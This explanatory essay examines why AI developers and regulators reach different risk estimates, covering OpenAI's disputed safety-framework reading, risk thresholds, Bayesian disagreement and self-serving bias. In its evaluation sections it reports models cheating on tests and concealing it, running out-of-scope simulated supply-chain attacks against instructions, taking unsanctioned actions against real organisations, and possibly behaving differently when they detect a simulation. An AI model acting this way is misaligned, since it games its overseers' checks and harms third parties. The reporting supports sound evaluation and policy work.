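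In the GPT-5.3-Codex report, OpenAI applied a different standard to long-range autonomy than to cyber skills. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and had relied on substitutes. It concluded that it had no evidence of the ability and did not apply the safeguards that it says depend on the model having it. Under the standard it used for cyber skills, the lack of a good test would have been a reason for caution.

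The evidence on autonomy was mixed. CAISI had seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI itself wrote that its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the problems in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios run by Irregular, a security company. When results are this mixed, the outcome depends largely on where the burden of proof lies.

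### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The decision about autonomy mattered because OpenAI's framework is unclear about whether a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment if it lacks long-range autonomy. Misalignment here means a model working against its developer's intentions. A table in the framework lists the danger and the required safeguards for each capability level. OpenAI must have the misalignment safeguards before it uses a model with High cyber capability on a large scale inside the company. The safeguards column makes no exception for models that lack long-range autonomy, but the column on dangers describes a model slipping past its controls "in conjunction with" that ability.

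OpenAI was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally. It monitored this use only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes. In the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

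The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitment. That could also violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the model had completed its full testing process. It said substitute tests and its internal experts' judgment had shown no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

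On the text alone, the critics have the better argument. The framework states the requirement without the condition, which a reader would have to infer from the description of the danger. But OpenAI's account of what it meant is plausible, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to defeat the company's controls. A separate table in the framework lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy, which fits OpenAI's reading somewhat better. Even so, a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the developer can explain the threshold's meaning after a model has reached it.

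In July, after the Hugging Face hack, some experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. In September, the Midas Project raised a new complaint about a second document, which OpenAI had published in May. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), OpenAI promises in this document to rate every new model from one to three in four risk categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the older framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

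### Thresholds for risk and for capability

A risk threshold would make some of these disagreements easier to see, because whoever sets it has to state how much harm is acceptable. Other industries do this routinely, and Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

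Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A risk threshold applies directly to the harm society cares about, so it does not penalise a capability that turns out to be harmless. It lets people compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and spend safety money consistently across them. A company that sets the threshold before it has a finished model to sell also has less room to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

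Risk is hard to estimate for frontier models because nobody has decades of accident records for them, and a strict limit gives a company a motive to produce a low estimate. Capability thresholds partly avoid these problems, because testers can measure what a model does much more easily than they can predict what criminals will do with it. But Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could cause great harm, and to pay less attention to how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict.

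They recommend using both. A developer would first state an acceptable level of risk, then work out the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and then estimate the capability level at which the risk would become too high. It would base its decisions mostly on that capability threshold. They think regulators should explore setting risk thresholds too, because a public body has the most legitimate claim to decide what risk the public should bear.

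### What experts agree on

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts in the autumn of 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people they invited from government, business, universities and civil society, 166 took part.

They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and disliked having companies set them for now and governments take over later (−1.03). They leaned slightly against governments setting thresholds alone (−0.42).

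Opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, and next on whether capability thresholds should determine when a developer pauses development. So the experts were more united on who should be able to check a threshold than on what should happen when a model reaches it. Private-sector respondents also differed from everyone else on several points:

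| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use training computation to identify systems that need more scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

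The last row is a problem for Koessler and colleagues' recommendation, because the people whose companies might have to follow it were neutral about it on average. But the private-sector group was small, probably about 25 people, and not all of them worked for frontier developers. Across 98 statements, a few gaps could also appear by chance. The survey did not directly cover whether thresholds were a good idea, which some respondents questioned in their comments.

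### Are developers' thresholds too lax?

The $C/H$ rule suggests that even an honest developer will set lax thresholds, because the developer bears only part of the harm. Critics mostly complain instead that developers do not stick to the thresholds they have. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, collects several cases, though she wrote it for a publication tied to the Midas Project and is hardly neutral. In one case, xAI said in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

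Another case is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher also criticises a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, saying it contains risk levels but no binding safeguards. If she is right, the law gives developers a reason to write weak rules, because they can be fined for breaking the rules they set themselves.

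These cases are good evidence that developers reinterpret or abandon inconvenient thresholds. They are weaker evidence of whether the original thresholds were too high, which nobody can determine without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Gallagher wants independent experts to write the standards under government oversight, as they do for company accounts in the United States. Dean Ball, whose opposing view she reports, thinks AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. It may be possible to combine the two positions by having a public body decide what probability of harm is tolerable and technical experts revise the corresponding test scores as the models change.

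## Why the same data leads to different risk estimates

Developers and regulators often disagree about the probability of harm itself, even when they have the same test results. This can happen when neither side is careless or dishonest, although a well-known theorem seems to imply otherwise.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Robert Aumann (1976) proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they meet two conditions, even if they have seen different evidence. First, they must have a common prior, meaning that they would have assigned the same probabilities as each other before seeing any evidence. Second, their current estimates must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

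In the proof, let $P$ be everything that is common knowledge between the two people, including their estimates $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the probability of event $A$. $P$ is consistent with several bodies of evidence that the first person might have, and she must arrive at $q_1$ on every one of them, because otherwise her estimate would not be common knowledge. Her probability of $A$ given $P$ is an average of these identical estimates, so it is also $q_1$. By the same reasoning, the second person's probability of $A$ given $P$ is $q_2$. Because they share a prior, $\Pr(A \mid P)$ is the same for both, so $q_1 = q_2$.

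Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin. An estimate of 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads in four tosses, so each may reasonably trust their own tosses more. They would then have to exchange revised estimates, perhaps several times.

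*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that two people who keep exchanging estimates and updating on what they hear will eventually agree, if they share a prior and each could have learned only a finite number of things. Even repeating an estimate can convey information. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Ann and Bob want to know how likely it is to be 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows how the other's numbers are grouped.

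The number is 1, so Ann says one third and Bob says one half. Ann learns from Bob's answer that the number is at most 4, but she already knew it was at most 3, so she says one third again. Bob now knows that Ann wasn't told 4–6, because she would then have worked out from his answer that the number was 4 and said she was certain. He therefore changes his answer to one third too.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. Their final estimate can also differ from the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence directly, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that this is rare.

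### Which conditions fail

If Aumann's theorem applied to Anthropic and the Commerce Department, a lasting disagreement between them would mean that one of them was reasoning badly or misreporting its view. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson wrote that honest disagreement is impossible according to this theory, but that Aumann's result required many strong assumptions. A developer and a regulator are unlikely to satisfy those assumptions.

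Risk estimates become common knowledge only if both sides state a probability and believe each other. In the Fable 5 dispute, neither side seems to have published one. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and officials treated it as serious, but each description fits a wide range of probabilities. A listener also learns little from a stated probability if they think the speaker has shaded it. They need to trust the speaker and know what the speaker could have been told, but a developer and a regulator each hold information that the other may not know exists.

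Disclosure can partly fix this, but it can't supply a common prior. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, noting that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. That might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, although such people may also suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to Aumann that people may disregard unpleasant information, which would lead to self-serving bias.

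Frontier AI has no long record of accidents, so it is hard to see where developers and regulators would get a common prior. An official who has spent twenty years investigating computer break-ins and an engineer who has watched several predicted disasters fail to happen both have evidence of a kind, but neither can write it down and share it with the other.

### Starting from different priors

Bayes' rule shows how much the prior matters. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

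$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Suppose a developer gives a prior probability of 1% to the claim that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack without help, and an official gives it 20%. The model then passes a test, and both agree that this result is ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. The developer's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. The official's go from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%.

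The table continues the example with two more results, each independent of the others and equally strong.

| Results seen | Developer | Official | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| One | 9% | 71% | 62 |
| Two | 50% | 96% | 46 |
| Three | 91% | 99.6% | 9 |

The official's odds are about 25 times the developer's in every row, because they agree on how strong the evidence is and so each result multiplies both their odds by the same amount. But the gap between their probabilities more than triples after the first result. Both responded correctly to the test, though an observer might conclude that it had polarised them or that one of them was ignoring it.

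Enough strong evidence brings developers and regulators close enough for practical purposes. By the third result, they would probably agree on what to do, unless their decision thresholds were very far apart. But the results have to be independent. Running the same test three times isn't enough, because if the test measures the wrong thing, it will do so each time.

### Disagreeing about what a test shows

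The developer and the official may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose that both now start at 20% and the model fails the test. The developer thinks a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time and a harmless one 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.1. The official agrees about the harmless model but thinks the testers gave the model too little time, so even a dangerous one would fail 70% of the time, which makes the ratio about 0.74. The developer's estimate falls to under 3%, while the official's falls only to about 16%.

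The official's worry is realistic. Testers usually cap how much computing power a model can use on a task, and AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable the model looks and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

People can also disagree about whether the same evidence indicates more risk or less. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these tendencies, it would probably catch more dangerous ones too. It also reasoned that much better behaviour in a future model might be a reason for more concern, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

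People can reasonably disagree about whether a model that cheats and hides it is more or less likely to have dangerous aims. Suppose two people both start with a 20% estimate that the model has such aims. If one thinks the observed cheating doubles the odds and the other thinks it halves them, they go from agreeing to holding estimates of 33% and 11% after seeing the same evidence.

### One set of runs, three results

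Before anyone can apply Bayes' rule to a test, somebody has to turn the raw runs into a result. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

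| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model's behavior was the same. There is a case for each treatment. If the aim is to learn whether Sol can do a programmer's job, a run in which it stole the answer is a failure. But an official worried about hacking may think that a model that breaks into the test has demonstrated the skill that worries them. Discarding the attempts avoids taking a side, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which made the interval extremely wide.

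METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the time-horizon test had produced weak evidence, METR relied mostly on its prior expectations, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems sensible, but a regulator who had expected a sudden jump in ability would have found little in the time-horizon results to rule it out.

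The problem extends beyond METR and beyond any one model. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Researchers in other fields have measured how much such choices can change results when nobody has a product to defend. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same data on football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant effect.

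The teams used different statistical methods and 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. Neither their prior beliefs, their expertise nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the spread in results. This matters for AI because honest, competent people can get different answers from the same data without favouring one beforehand. The teams did mostly agree on the direction, and anyone who saw all 29 results would have learned more than from any one of them. An AI evaluation usually comes with one analysis, although testers as open as METR may provide three.

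The study doesn't show how large the spread would be for AI evaluations. Testers make different choices, such as how to score a run and how much computing power to allow, and METR's figures suggest that even one such choice can greatly affect the result.

### From test conditions to the deployed model

Assessors still have to make guesses after a test is scored, as UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show. In September 2026 the institute reported that Astra had carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that others rely on. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and the cyber classifiers were switched off. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

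An assessor estimating the risk from the model customers use has to judge whether Astra would behave the same way outside a simulation and how often the safeguards would stop it. The institute considered the first point its main limitation, because Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated. The institute thought the model might attempt such attacks elsewhere, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them.

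Suppose a developer and an official both start from the same 29.2% attack rate. The developer guesses that Astra would attack half as often in a real setting and that the safeguards would stop 99% of the attempts, so attacks would succeed in about 0.15% of comparable tasks. The official expects no change in behaviour and thinks the safeguards would stop 90%, which gives 2.9%, about twenty times as much. Both sets of assumptions are invented for illustration.

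In an earlier round of AISI testing, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled. An OpenAI spokesperson said the incident involved reduced safeguards and "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This is a fair point about the danger the released product poses to the public, but a weaker one about the model's inclinations. A classifier can block an attack, but it doesn't explain why the model attempted one.

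In December AISI published a capability test with a much more decisive score. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A standard 95% interval puts GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this test above about 74%, so chance explains very little of any disagreement about what the result means.

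Someone who wants to play the result down can find good reasons in AISI's own account, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The safeguards were off, and no human defenders were watching the network. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. OpenAI added that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

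There are also good reasons to think the results understate the risk. AISI said that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper could all have improved the results. It presented them as a minimum and thought the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it had shown, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

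More testing can settle part of this. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the configuration error helped. OpenAI and AISI also seem fairly close on what GPT-6 Astra can do, since OpenAI concluded that the model met the company's own Critical threshold for cyber capability. The bigger uncertainty is how often attackers will get past the released model's safeguards, and a test with the safeguards off can't measure that.

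### What people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

A test score is mostly evidence about the present, such as what a model did under certain conditions. How much sharing scores helps therefore depends on how many disagreements are about present facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure this for public arguments about AI.

The study used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind each conclusion, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, value judgments and definitions. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

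For each topic, the models then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They checked whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, looked for the premises that clashed. They counted a clash as a root disagreement if it would remain after the speakers settled the others. For existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, 7,526 of 9,182 pairs disagreed.

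If every premise were equally likely to cause a clash, each type of premise would account for the same share of root disagreements as it does of all premises. The table compares these two shares for existential risk and for the effect of AI on jobs.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: root disagreements | Existential risk: premises | Jobs: root disagreements | Jobs: premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
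| Causal belief | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Value judgment | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

In the debate on existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causal beliefs and forecasts. One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in a third debate, about AI companions and human relationships, but that sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

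If developers and regulators argue in the same way, sharing test scores would not resolve most of their root disagreements. Someone who expects safeguards to fail under determined attack can accept every number in a report on the model's abilities and still expect disaster. Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful about research that tests the causal beliefs directly, and about forecasts, which people can check as events unfold.

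It is unclear, though, how far the finding applies to developers and regulators. Podcast guests talk about the whole future of AI, while a developer and a regulator usually have to decide about one model. In the Fable 5 dispute, much depended on what the jailbreak had unlocked, which is a matter of current fact. The guests also weren't negotiating, and most of the pairs never spoke to each other. In a real conversation, some of the clashes might have disappeared once the speakers explained themselves, and new ones might have appeared.

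The low share for facts may be partly because speakers tend to present as fact the claims they expect listeners to accept, such as Yampolskiy's premise that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. The categories also overlap. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree over whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to disasters that allow no second chance. The models classified this disagreement as factual, but it could as easily count as a forecast.

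Two doctoral students checked the extraction of the arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. That is reassuring about the premises, but the students did not check how the models had classified the disagreements, and the main finding depends on that classification. Values may also be easy to miss because speakers often leave them unsaid. The models inferred unstated premises, and this step produced 42.5% of the value judgments in the data. Koçak and colleagues also cite a separate project in which opposing experts debated for months and likewise differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

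The study compares what people said but doesn't explain why they believed it. For example, guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, but a transcript can't show whether they understood the technology better or had more to lose from being pessimistic.

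## Self-serving bias and failed negotiations

People tend to lean towards answers they stand to gain from, often without noticing. Psychologists call this self-serving bias, and it can make two people disagree even if both are honest and have read the same evidence.

In 1979 the psychologists Messick and Sentis asked people to imagine that one worker had earned $25 for seven hours and to name fair pay for another who had worked ten. People who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker named $35.24 on average, while those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker named $30.29 (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992, *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*). Equal hourly pay would give the ten-hour worker about $35.70 and equal total pay would give $25, so each group could lean towards a respectable principle that suited it.

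*Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations* (Dezső and Loewenstein, 2019) distinguishes self-serving bias from ordinary selfishness. A selfish negotiator knows she is asking for more than her fair share and will give way to save a deal, but a self-serving one refuses to compromise because she sincerely believes her demand is objectively fair.

### When a deal is possible

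Suppose a regulator and a developer are negotiating over how many weeks to delay a model, and an arbiter will decide if they fail to agree. The regulator expects the arbiter to impose $E_R$ weeks and the developer expects $E_D$. Fighting the case would cost them the equivalent of $c_R$ and $c_D$ weeks. The regulator wants a long delay, so it will accept any deal of at least $E_R - c_R$ weeks. The developer wants a short one and will accept at most $E_D + c_D$. A delay that suits both exists only if

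$$E_R - c_R \le E_D + c_D, \quad \text{or} \quad E_R - E_D \le c_R + c_D.$$

The two sides can settle only if the gap between their expected outcomes is no larger than the total they would lose by fighting. The table shows three invented cases in which each side would lose the equivalent of 4 weeks by fighting.

| Regulator expects | Developer expects | Regulator's minimum | Developer's maximum | Delays that suit both |
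|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | None |
| 9 weeks | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 to 7 weeks |
| 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 3 weeks | 11 weeks | 3 to 11 weeks |

If the arbiter would have imposed 7 weeks, any deal between 3 and 11 weeks would have left both sides in the top row better off than fighting. They fight only because their optimism keeps them from seeing this.

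The condition depends on how the two expectations compare, not on whether they are accurate. If both sides expected 20 weeks, they would settle easily, on terms much too harsh for the developer. An agreement is therefore poor evidence that either side judged the case correctly.

Settling saves only the costs that the two sides have not yet incurred. In the middle row, once each side has incurred half its costs of fighting, settling would save only 4 weeks of combined costs. That is less than the gap, which is still 6 weeks, so the deal that was available at the start is no longer possible.

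Legal scholars have long used this reasoning to explain why some lawsuits reach trial. Richard Posner, whom Thompson and Loewenstein cite, called "mutual optimism" the main obstacle to settling out of court. Mutual optimism can arise by chance, when both sides happen to misjudge a case in their own favour, but self-serving bias would make it the usual pattern.

### The accident-case experiments

George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer looked for that pattern in a series of experiments. In their first article on the accident case, *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), they cited an estimate that 95% of civil disputes settle and tried to explain why the rest do not. The participants were undergraduates and law students at two universities.

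The experimenters paired people up as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 over a collision. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and both knew that the other had the same file and that a judge had read it and decided on an award. Each privately predicted the award and said what settlement would be fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes they submitted sealed bids, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees if the bids did not meet. If they never agreed, the defendant had to pay the judge's award, which was $30,560.

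The real stakes were small. In the 1995 version, the defendant started with $10 and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1, according to Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Anyone whose prediction came within $5,000 of the award earned another dollar. That bonus gave participants a reason to predict honestly, and the experimenters had given both sides the same information about the case.

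*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), which looks back on the series, reports that plaintiffs' predictions were still almost twice as high as defendants' on average. In the 1993 experiment, the size of the bias strongly predicted which pairs would fail to settle. Participants also seemed to care more about getting a settlement they considered fair than about maximizing their expected earnings.

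A link between biased predictions and failed talks does not prove that the bias caused the failures. Combative people, for example, might both make extreme predictions and refuse to compromise. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) addressed this problem by varying when pairs learned their roles. Half the pairs learned them before reading the file and making their predictions, and the other half learned them afterwards, just before bargaining.

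Everyone therefore knew their role during the bargaining. Plaintiffs in both groups had the same reasons to bluff, faced the same legal fees and argued from the same file, and chance should have spread combative people evenly between the groups. The only difference was whether people knew, while reading and predicting, which answer would benefit them. Pairs who knew their roles while reading settled less often, which biased reading can explain and bluffing cannot. Autor adds that when people learned their roles no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for how far apart the two sides' perceptions were, as one would expect if learning roles early affected settlement by pushing those perceptions apart.

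In a 1997 experiment that used the same case and also tested a way to reduce the bias, Babcock and colleagues found that plaintiffs predicted $6,562 more than defendants on average in pairs that settled, and $41,800 more in pairs that did not. A pair that never settled paid a total of $50,000 in fees. By the bargaining condition, a pair $41,800 apart could have settled at the first exchange of bids. After that, only $40,000 in fees remained to be saved, so no payment would have suited both sides.

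AI company staff and government officials always know their roles before they read an evaluation. If the 1995 result carries over, this makes them more likely to fail to reach an agreement. There is no easy way to have them read the evaluation before they know their roles.

### Pay disputes

Thompson and Loewenstein studied the same bias in simulated strikes. In their first experiment, 42 business students played a union and a steel company negotiating over wages. Both sides read the same five pages and privately wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair wage. The union side wrote $10.61 an hour on average and the management side $10.46. Each dollar of hourly wage was worth $4 million to the union and $5 million to the company. Pairs with wider gaps had longer strikes. They estimated that a 15-cent gap was associated with about two extra days of strike, in a game where the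 average strike lasted 7.4 days.

The second experiment, with 180 participants, gave some evidence about how the bias works. Participants negotiated in pairs, one representing teachers and the other a school board, over a salary between $24,000 and $26,000. Some pairs also received background information containing points for each side, which a separate group had judged to be balanced overall. Afterwards, participants recalled an average of 4.2 facts that supported their own side and 3.5 that supported the other. Those whose recall was more one-sided also tended to hold more one-sided views of a fair salary, though this link was weak for the teachers.

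The teachers and board members did not rate the facts that helped them as more important, which suggested that the bias came from memory and not from how they weighed the evidence. Based on the later accident-case work, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) instead attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. The two findings may be compatible, because the teachers and board members rated only the facts they had remembered, while participants in the accident case rated 16 arguments that the experimenters supplied, including ones they might otherwise have forgotten.

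Thompson and Loewenstein concluded that giving negotiators more information "can throw fuel on the fires of dispute". Their results support only part of this. Teachers who read the background material considered a higher salary fair ($25,273) than those who did not ($25,122), but the board's view did not change significantly. Pairs with the material were also less likely to settle on the obvious midpoint of $25,000 (22% compared with 43%), but their strikes did not last longer on average. The material consisted of arguments for each side, not measurements of anything the two sides disagreed about.

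Babcock, Loewenstein and Wang found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 1996. They asked school board presidents and heads of teachers' unions in Pennsylvania to list comparable nearby districts, which negotiators use to argue over teachers' pay. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the board presidents consistently listed districts with low salaries and the union heads listed ones with high salaries. Strikes were much more likely where the two lists overlapped little.

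The study is valuable because its subjects were real negotiators facing real strikes, but it was not an experiment. Autor points out that the negotiators may have answered strategically, and that something else may have caused both the differing lists and the strikes. For example, a bitter local dispute could have caused both.

The argument over marginal risk resembles the lists of comparable districts, because each side chooses its own baseline. A developer may compare its model with a competitor's latest release, while an official compares it with the tools of 2021. Both baselines are defensible, but each may also favor the side that chose it.

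### Later tests

Loewenstein co-authored nearly all the studies above, so independent tests carry extra weight. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As before, fewer pairs settled when people knew their role before reading the file. But the effect was substantially smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model in which the timing had no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication successful, which overstates this result. Their evidence on the mechanism is stronger. They found that people's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole drop in settlements. The original study was probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is not a reliable guide to how often real talks will fail.

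Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, tested a closely related bias, overconfidence. They gave 190 people either an easy or a hard quiz. People tend to overrate themselves after an easy quiz because they forget that everyone else found it easy too. Pairs then bargained over a sum of money that depended on their joint performance, and got nothing if they failed to agree within ten minutes. After the easy quiz 15% of pairs failed, compared with 4% after the hard one, but these are only about seven pairs and two pairs, so the exact ratio is unreliable. All the failures after the easy quiz came from pairs with the smaller of two sums to divide. When the sum was larger, people made larger opening demands but conceded enough to reach a deal.

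Parties to real lawsuits also make costly misjudgments. *More Than a Feelin'* cites a study of civil cases that went to trial or arbitration between 2002 and 2005. Of the plaintiffs who turned down an offer, 61% were awarded less than the offer, and their average loss was $43,100. Only 24% of defendants would have done better to settle, but their mistakes cost them an average of $1.14 million. These figures are consistent with overoptimism on both sides but don't prove it. A plaintiff who gambles on a small chance of a huge award will usually lose, even with accurate expectations. The figures also exclude cases that settled, in which people may have judged better.

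### Other reasons negotiations fail

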